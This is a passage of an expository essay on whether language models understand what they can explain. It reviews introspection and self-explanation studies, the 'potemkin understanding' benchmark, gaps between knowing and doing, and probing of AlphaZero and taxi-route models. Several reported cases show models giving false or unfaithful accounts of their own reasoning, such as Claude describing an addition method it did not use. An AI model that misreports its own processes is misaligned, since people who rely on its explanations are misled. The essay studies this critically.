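One solution is to give a model random preferences and then ask about them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was buying a flat. The researchers gave each character a random weight for each of five features, such as ceiling height. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The table shows the correlation between these reports and the weights inferred from the models' choices.

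| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them from examples | After extra training in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. They also could not have looked back at their choices, which were in other conversations. The extra training used only half of the characters at a time, and the models' reports improved for the other half. Their reports also improved for preferences that the researchers had not given them.

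Accurate reports can also appear without any training in reporting. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Partway through training, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with its own reports. With more practice at choosing, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Like the German children, this model was good at the task before it could accurately report how it did it. The smaller models learned to choose about equally well but did not learn to report accurately.

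Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers. In versions that reported accurately, the same layer mattered most for choosing and for reporting. In the other versions, choosing depended most on a layer 11 layers later. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if training has stored it early enough for the parts that produce reports to use it. In support of this, a smaller model's reports became more accurate when they made it store its preferences in earlier layers. But the evidence comes from simple, invented preferences and may not apply to something like addition.

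### Rewarding honest explanations

Training in self-report seems to transfer less well when the influences are more varied. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether they changed a model's answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report might lead the model to say that Jordan wanted to take credit rather than to help. A faithful explanation would mention the word if it changed the answer and leave it out if it made no difference.

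Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models to say whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well, but still failed to mention the influential words when they explained their decisions. Their explanations improved only when the researchers rewarded them for mentioning the right words, going from almost no correlation with the real influences to as much as 0.66. This improvement carried over to new sets of questions. Training on random words helped one of the two models slightly when the influence was a biased remark by the user, but did not help the other.

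A correct self-report doesn't necessarily mean that a model has examined itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict their own internal activity, and found that simple programs that saw only the input did about as well. They also questioned *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which some Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had inserted a concept directly into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials that used only the wording of the prompt to push a model towards the concept. The four open models they tested often reported this as tampering too, so the models may have noticed only that something was unusual.

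Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guessing from the input. But the models may have learned facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, without observing their own decisions as they made them. This matters little to someone who only wants to know what a model prefers, but it matters more when a model explains a single answer, because the model may not have done what it usually does.

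### Wrong about the method, right about the sum

Claude's false account of how it added is poor evidence that it cannot add. It gave the right answer and described a correct way to reach it. It also used the same internal step to work out the year of a citation and to continue a column of costs in a table, where nobody had asked it to add anything. Defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it is different, because that does count against understanding the concept.

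A false self-report can still mislead someone who relies on it to find mistakes. A person who adds by longhand and sometimes forgets to carry will make errors only in sums that require carrying. A model whose explanation describes this method, but which actually relies on a rough estimate, could also get 31 + 42 wrong, which requires no carrying. This is one reason Queloz and Beckmann doubt that abilities go together in language models as they do in people.

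Benny, the pupil who wrote 2/10 as 1.2, accurately described how he converted fractions to decimals, but his method was wrong. Claude, by contrast, described a correct method of addition that it had not used. To judge whether either of them understands arithmetic, a teacher has to check whether the method they describe is sound and whether they can use it on new problems, as well as whether they used it to get their answer.

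## Language models that define a concept and then misapply it

Claude added two numbers correctly but gave a false account of how it did so. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, made a more worrying mistake with a poem. When researchers asked it what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have fitted, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it does not.

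Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use "potemkin" to mean a wrong answer that a model gives about a concept after passing a test that, in a person, would show understanding of it. The name comes from the legendary villages that had impressive fronts and nothing behind them. If models often make such mistakes, exams written for people are a poor guide to what models understand.

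### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher judges whether a pupil understands haiku by asking for a definition and perhaps looking at an attempt or two. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with one good question.

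The formal version of the argument starts with *X*, the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Only one interpretation, *f*correct, is right. *F*people is the set of all interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is then a set *S* of test items, with none to spare, such that

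if *f* is in *F*people and *f*(*x*) = *f*correct(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*correct.

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept can get every item in the keystone right.

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct 5-7-5 rule, a 5-8-5 rule, and a rule that accepts any three-line poem. A teacher shows them a 5-8-5 poem about the moon and asks whether it is a haiku. Only people with the correct interpretation answer no, so this single question is a keystone. Now suppose a model applies the 5-7-5 rule except to poems about animals, where it accepts any three lines. It passes the teacher's test and then accepts a 5-8-5 poem about a cat, a mistake the teacher had no reason to test for because no pupil makes it.

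A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*correct on a keystone but not everywhere else. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human tests are valid for models if *F*model = *F*people, where *F*model is the set of interpretations that models can have. This condition is stricter than necessary. It would be enough if every misunderstanding a model can have were also one that people can have, since the keystone rules those out. You cannot tell from an exam score whether the condition holds, because a model with an inhuman misunderstanding can pass the exam too. A high score predicts a high score on similar exam questions, but it is much weaker evidence about the other tasks for which people want to use the model.

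### Seven models and 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme (near rhyme); 9 ideas from game theory; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept and personally graded the definitions. The models then had to classify examples as true or false instances of the concept, generate new examples to order, and edit examples, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku so that it became a proper one. The whole set contained 3,159 labelled items.

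The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right, or about 211 out of 224. The potemkin rate measures how often a model that had defined a concept correctly then misapplied it. For yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues report twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. The table gives both figures for classification.

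| Model | Classifying: potemkin rate | Classifying: answers wrong | Generating: potemkin rate | Editing: potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
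| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for the overall classification rate, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the potemkin rate as the proportion of questions a model gets wrong, but the rate is double that proportion. A reader will therefore take 0.55 to mean that models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they misclassified about a quarter. The undoubled figure of 27.5 per cent would also mislead, by making the models look better than they are, because pure guessing gets only half of such questions wrong. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses fail, so the share of wrong answers is *w* = (1 − *k*)/2, and 1 − *k* = 2*w*. A rate of 0.55 is therefore what a model would score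 if it knew 45 per cent of the answers and tossed a coin for the others. This is a sensible measure as long as anyone who compares models with people doubles the people's errors too. For example, a student who misclassified one example in ten would have a potemkin rate of 0.20.

### Mistakes that may not be misunderstandings

The choice of examples and markers affects these rates more than the doubling does. Averaged over the seven models, about 21 per cent of classifications were wrong in game theory, 27 per cent for literary techniques and 35 per cent for biases. DeepSeek-R1 got 9 per cent wrong in game theory but 41 per cent for biases. The bias examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a young man worries because his girlfriend never shows him anything on her phone, and the question is whether he shows naive cynicism, the habit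 of assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself. Three psychologists judged each case, and Mancoridis and colleagues treated the majority view as correct. When the psychologists split two to one, a model that agreed with the dissenter was counted as misapplying the concept.

The generation task required more than an example of the concept. One prompt might require a slant rhyme about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". Another required a three-by-three table of payoffs for two players, with no number repeated and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake while choosing those 18 numbers. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory prompt and GPT-4o failed seven out of nine, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made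 no mistakes when it wrote examples of biases.

Some tasks also require a skill that has little to do with the concept. GPT-4o could define a haiku but failed to complete one whose first line was blank except for its last word, "man". Language models read text in chunks of letters that do not match syllables, so a model may know the 5-7-5 rule and still miscount. Lacking a separate skill does not explain the failure on the ABAB poem, because GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme. It also does not explain another example, in which GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but could not name a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

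Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition alone is too weak a test, since a student who can recite the quadratic formula may not understand it. They therefore simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model went on to answer ten more questions about using it. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call this gain modest, but the share more than doubled. The standard is also severe if it requires all ten answers to be right, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

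### Asking a model to mark its own examples

A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like a pupil who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or because it has several conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each one was an example. For instance, a model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then be asked whether they are a slant rhyme.

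They doubled the share of disagreements, as before, to get an incoherence score. The average was 0.22, so models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time, but the models varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.04 and 0.03. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from conflicting ideas inside the model. This fits GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent and still had potemkin rates of about a half. Its mistakes must come from a consistent misreading of the concepts, or from labels that were open to dispute.

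The second procedure for measuring potemkins needs no human markers and can cover any subject. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five more questions that test the same idea, answers them, and grades those answers without being told that they are its own. Because a model may mark everything as correct, it also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that. The procedure counts a potemkin whenever the model marks an original answer wrong or an altered one right.

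In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two are third cousins, which is correct because they share great-great-grandparents. But when the model graded this answer, it marked it wrong.

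The overall rate was 0.62, so about 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the test misses every wrong answer that the marker accepts. They take a rejection as a sign of misunderstanding, since the model either gave a wrong answer or, as Claude did, rejected a right one. But the procedure also counts failures that have little to do with the concept. The instructions told the marker to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct, so a slip in arithmetic could lead to a rejection. The model may also have failed to plant an error when asked to, in which case a marker that correctly approved the answer was still counted as wrong.

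The two self-marking tests also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but they were among the three best models on the exam questions, with rates of 0.36 and 0.46. The reasoning model o3-mini was the most consistent about its examples but did worse on the exam questions, with a rate of 0.66. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their rankings should be more similar. The exam-question test may partly measure how strictly a model marks.

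In a similar, earlier test, *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) asked models including GPT-4o and o1-preview to explain 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects, write multiple-choice questions from each explanation, and answer the questions without seeing the explanation. The paper reports that the models explained concepts better than they answered the questions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.36 with scores on an established exam, which leaves about 87 per cent of the variation unexplained. The models also wrote the answer key, so a low score may show only that some questions were bad.

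### Nobody gave the test to people

The argument of Mancoridis and colleagues depends on the claim that anyone who can define one of these concepts correctly can also use it. They write that "we have faith" in people who can clearly define a haiku. But in Hestenes's figures, most of the physics students could state Newton's third law and few could use it, so such faith is sometimes misplaced.

The framework accounts for this by defining a keystone as a test that only people who understand the concept can pass. If students can state Newton's third law without understanding it, then stating the law is not a keystone, and their mistakes are not potemkins. But this definition makes it true by definition that people never have potemkins. Before anyone can call a model's mistake inhuman, they have to show that defining a slant rhyme or Pareto optimality is a keystone for people.

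Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They judged "qualitatively" that people who understood the concepts would not fail, and supported this with examples picked to show mistakes that people would not normally make. Nobody appears to have published results for people on the same items since. Researchers could run the experiment cheaply by asking students to define the 32 concepts and giving those who succeed the same classification questions. People might well do better than the models did, especially on rhymes and triangles, but it is not known by how much. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an error rate of 27.5 per cent after a correct definition is alarming or ordinary.

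Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Students who say that the truck pushes harder than the car follow a common belief about strength, whereas no belief about rhyme leads from "out" to "soft". This is their best argument, and it is fairly convincing for the poem but less so as a general account of people. The framework describes each person's understanding as one function that gives one answer to each question, but the Montreal students who took the same physics test twice within a week changed nearly a third of their answers. Benny thought that 3/10 + 4/10 was .7 and that .3 + .4 was .07, and saw no conflict. People too can hold contradictory ideas and use whichever one a question suggests.

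Models therefore differ from people in degree, and perhaps in kind. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace the difference to the way models use dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku has met many pupils and knows roughly how far to trust the definition. Someone who reads a model's definition has no such experience. Whatever the cause of the difference, the potemkin results suggest that, at least for the models of early 2025, it was a mistake to trust a model's definition as one would trust a good pupil's.

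### Explaining how to compare 9.9 and 9.11

The same gap appears with procedures. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. It answered that 9.11 is larger and that 9.11 − 9.9 is 0.21, when the correct difference is −0.79. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model explained that one should align the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. It applied this method to the same two numbers and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. GPT-4o also got the comparison wrong but explained the method correctly. It defended its wrong answer by pointing to software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

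Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and proposes three causes. First, a model represents a number by averaging over the contexts in which it has appeared, so its representation of "9.11" reflects dates and version numbers as well as the number's value. Second, the parts of the model that produce new values can only approximate exact operations. Third, a model trained to predict the next word learns both to describe a procedure and to produce answers, but nothing in that training makes it follow the described procedure when it answers.

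*Comprehension Without Competence* is mainly an argument about how models work, unlike the potemkin study. Zhang supports it by examining how models represent numbers, tracing calculations through their layers, and testing arithmetic and logic in the Llama 2, Claude and GPT-4 families. The models had no tools and could not write out their reasoning before answering. The findings are therefore good evidence that a model can state a procedure but fail to follow it when it answers immediately. They are weaker evidence for Zhang's prediction that the problem will persist in larger and newer models with the same design.

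The main reason to doubt Zhang's argument comes from Zhang's own survey of earlier work. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of logic gates of the corresponding size can solve. For instance, it can work out 23 × 17 by writing 23 × 10 = 230, then 23 × 7 = 161, then 230 + 161 = 391. Zhang thinks this works around the weakness without fixing it. But most people also need paper for this calculation, and we don't conclude that they don't understand multiplication. Reasoning models have also improved a lot since 2025. A model that couldn't reliably follow rules probably couldn't have produced the computer-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026.

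Other researchers call the same problem the "knowing-doing gap". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm for a puzzle and then fail to follow it, partly because they lose track of the state of the game between moves. A standard remedy is to have a computer run the model's algorithm. When this works, the model's explanation must have been complete and correct, down to details that a textbook might skip. The model failed only in carrying out the procedure, like someone who can teach long division but slips in the tenth digit. A mistake in comparing 9.9 and 9.11 is harder to excuse this way, because the comparison takes only one step.

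### What has changed by 2026

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on the leading models of 2026, so there is no direct measure of how far the gap has narrowed. The closest evidence comes from tests for the same kind of gap on other tasks.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three older and smaller openly available models on stories about what other people know. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet of biscuits that have gone mouldy. One question might be whether the shopper knows about the mould, and the next whether the shopper will pay or complain. Llama 3.1 8B answered the first kind of question correctly 99.4 per cent of the time and the second kind only 28.9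 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The model was leaning towards the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what somebody who knew about the mould would do.

When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder of what the person in the story knew, Llama's predictions of behaviour rose to 63.2 per cent correct. Brief extra training on a related question raised this to 69.7 per cent. So part of the gap came from Llama not using knowledge that it had. Similarly, people in the sugar factory experiments who had received the explanation used it only when they also had to think aloud. The gap also depended heavily on the test. In one of the other sets of stories, the difference between recognising and applying ranged from 9 points to slightly below zero, and in another, one model was better at applying than at recognising.

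Models that act over many steps still sometimes state a rule and break it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines agents playing poker. In one hand, the agent put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price of staying in at 0.167 of the pot. It restated the rule that it should raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05, which it did, but then decided not to raise because its hand had only "marginal strength". Mistakes of this kind, where the agent had sensible numbers and the right rule but made a decision that did not follow from them, made up 33.4 per cent of the errors. Another 37.8 per cent came from misjudging the chance of winning, and the rest were close calls.

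When a model both reasons and acts, it is easy to blame the wrong stage for a failure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents that manage stock week after week, points out that an agent with a poor result may have missed a fall in demand, or noticed it and still placed the wrong order. Comparing the agent with a perfect manager who can see the true demand does not distinguish these failures. An evaluator can separate them by comparing the agent with an ideal manager who sees only what the agent sees, and by recording when the agent's reasoning first names the problem and whether its orders then change.

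Tests of leading 2026 models on difficult professional tasks report smaller gaps. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) measured how often models making cancer treatment decisions had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. This gap ranged from 3.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1 per cent for Qwen 3.6-Plus. These figures are not comparable with potemkin rates, because holding back is different from misusing a concept, and a doctor who is unsure ought to ask for further advice. The lowest figure also does not indicate the best performance, because Gemini narrowed the gap by committing more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

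Physics students can recite laws they cannot use, but language models now do very well on standard physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade the leading benchmarks. They found faults in the evaluations, and the best models had come close to the highest scores the benchmarks allow. Faulty marking may also have inflated earlier estimates of the gap between defining and applying concepts in other subjects, and the disputed labels for psychological biases are an obvious place to look.

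Language models still have trouble reasoning with unfamiliar rules. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a third model had to reason within Aristotle's physics instead of Newton's. A trial counted as a pass only if every part was right, and 6 out of 15 passed. Some answers avoided the forbidden Newtonian terms but were still plainly Newtonian in content. Physics students tend to do the opposite, using Newton's terms while reasoning in ways he rejected. But people also find it hard to keep strictly to an unfamiliar theory, so failing this test is much weaker evidence of misunderstanding than rhyming "soft" with "out".

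## Machines that can do more than they say

GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but failed to use it. The chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, plays better than any person but cannot explain its moves because it has no language. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may rely on ideas that no player has put into words.

### Teaching world champions from examples

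Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network. For any chess position, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented each concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each number in *z*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers found and filtered concepts in four steps.

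1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. A computer then searched for the simplest *v* that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every move.
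3. They found other positions that fitted the same *v* and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero, which usually chose the wrong move there. They kept only concepts that this "student" could learn, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They dropped another 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because these were not consistently easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters.

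The student learned faster from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the chosen positions probably had something in common.

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players were not told what the concepts were. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

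| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Across the 13 concepts, the combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same trade would leave White losing.

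The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it shows at most that such teaching can work. The players may have scored higher only because they learned that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for world champions, who routinely look for surprising moves, than for weaker players.

The method does not produce a written description of any concept. The grandmasters learned much as chick sexers do, by seeing cases along with the right answers.

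### Reading information out of a network

Researchers often look for information inside a network by probing. They record the network's internal activity on many inputs for which they know the answer to some question, such as whether White controls the centre of the board. They then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the answer from the activity, and test it on new inputs. If it predicts well, the activity contains the information. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used methods of this kind in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) and found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, although nobody had put them there.

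The main weakness of probing is that a network may not use the information a probe can read. A dentist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of their teeth, but the child does not learn their age that way. Beckmann and Queloz therefore hold that activity inside a model represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour.

Researchers can test this by changing the activity, as they did with Claude's addition features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge.

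### Facts that never reach the answer

Probing suggests that language models contain facts that they leave out of their answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three openly available models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another model judge which were correct. They paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

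The result depends on where the score comes from. Some scores used only the model's output, such as its probability of giving an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer was right. The internal score came from a probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on other questions.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model, Gemma 2, gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones makes eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, its judgements of whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

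The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. On average it was 40 per cent better than the best output-based score, equivalent, for example, to ordering 70 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50. The improvement was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama 3.

On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, because if a model gives only four different wrong answers, a random ranking will put the correct one first one time in five. But models probably give many more wrong names than that when asked about authors or spouses.

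Gekhman and colleagues compare this gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is imperfect, because people in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it, whereas here the probe, rather than the model, often picked out the right answer. When asked directly, Gemma was as confident in "BMW Group" as in "Volvo Buses". The experiment shows that the model held the information in a form the probe could read but did not use it to answer. It covers only fairly small models, so the gap may be different in larger ones.

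The hidden facts were also hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues picked whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe scored highest, accuracy was only 23.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the model's usual answer. It would have reached 32 per cent if the missing correct answers had been among the candidates.

### A taxi model that loses its place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-style models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models had to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and their internal activity seemed to contain the taxi's location.

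However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players may drop a disc into any column that is not full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

They therefore reconstructed the map that the models' routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models also did badly when the researchers forced them to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

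Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside one of these models, which had learned from random routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To check that the model used this information, they overwrote the taxi's position with that of another intersection near the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that was right for the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it did so in only 8 per cent of trials when they substituted a random intersection.

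The errors occurred because the model lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so it can mistake one for another when the signal for the current position is weak. This happens mostly on long trips, while the taxi is still far from its destination. Such situations were very rare in training, where trips started about nine moves from the destination, whereas half of the test trips were at least 32 moves long. Many of these mistakes don't affect the route, because the model stores intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. But when it confuses two intersections with different legal turns, it may send the taxi down a street that does not exist.

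When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on trips with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. More than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, so either the repair was crude or the model had problems other than losing track of its position.

Vafa and colleagues may still be right about the models that learned from shortest routes, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection from those models for only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections. Beckmann and colleagues' study also shows the limit of probing, because they could read the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the random-route model but did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

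### Sound procedures that shortcuts outweigh

Less reliable mechanisms in a model can also outweigh a sound one. Queloz and Beckmann describe research that found a mechanism in language models for judging whether an argument is logically valid. Other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible, so a model is more likely to accept an argument concluding that all apples are fruits than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions. People are similarly biased towards arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

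*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler task, closing the parentheses in a line of code. For example, "print(str(str(123" needs three closing parentheses. All seven models tested could close one or two, but GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, always failed with three or four.

Rai and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Many heads favoured the wrong number of parentheses, but a few were reliable. One head in CodeLlama, a model for writing code, was right almost every time, while the whole model was right 96 per cent of the time. When they strengthened the ten most reliable heads in GPT-2 XL, the model's accuracy with three or four parentheses rose from zero to about 100 per cent.

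None of GPT-2 XL's heads was reliable for all four numbers of parentheses, so the success came from a combination of heads. Rai and colleagues chose those heads by checking them against the right answers, and every test line followed the same few templates. Part of the competence therefore came from the researchers, and the model did not already have a complete procedure that only needed strengthening. But strengthening heads cannot create arbitrary abilities. When the researchers tried the same method on arithmetic, GPT-2 XL still got every addition and subtraction wrong.

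### How far this resembles tacit knowledge

Like a chick sexer, AlphaZero shows its skill in what it does, and people can learn some of that skill from examples. But chick sexers can say where they look, and Biederman and Shiffrar wrote a page of instructions based on what they learned from one chick sexer. AlphaZero cannot answer questions in words, so its lack of explanations is no evidence about how well it understands chess. A language model can answer questions, but it may give a false account of how it works, as Claude did when it explained how it adds numbers.

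It may also be impossible to write down instructions for playing as AlphaZero does. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent ideas that people lack, or they may represent the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

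The comparison with human tacit knowledge is weakest for the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found. Tacit knowledge shows in performance, so a chick sexer who never sorted a chick correctly would not have it. But a fact that a model does not produce in 1,000 attempts may not affect anything the model does.

A model that contains the right answer but never gives it is no better for a user than one that lacks it, but the difference matters to developers because the remedies differ. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a model without a sound procedure needs more basic training, while one that has the procedure but fails to use it may need only further training in when to apply it, or more room to reason before it answers.

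## What a fluent explanation shows, in people and in AI systems

AlphaZero plays very well but cannot explain its moves, while GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to apply it. These cases show that explaining and understanding can occur without each other, but not how much weight a good explanation deserves when a listener has little other evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work that out.

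### Putting a number on an explanation

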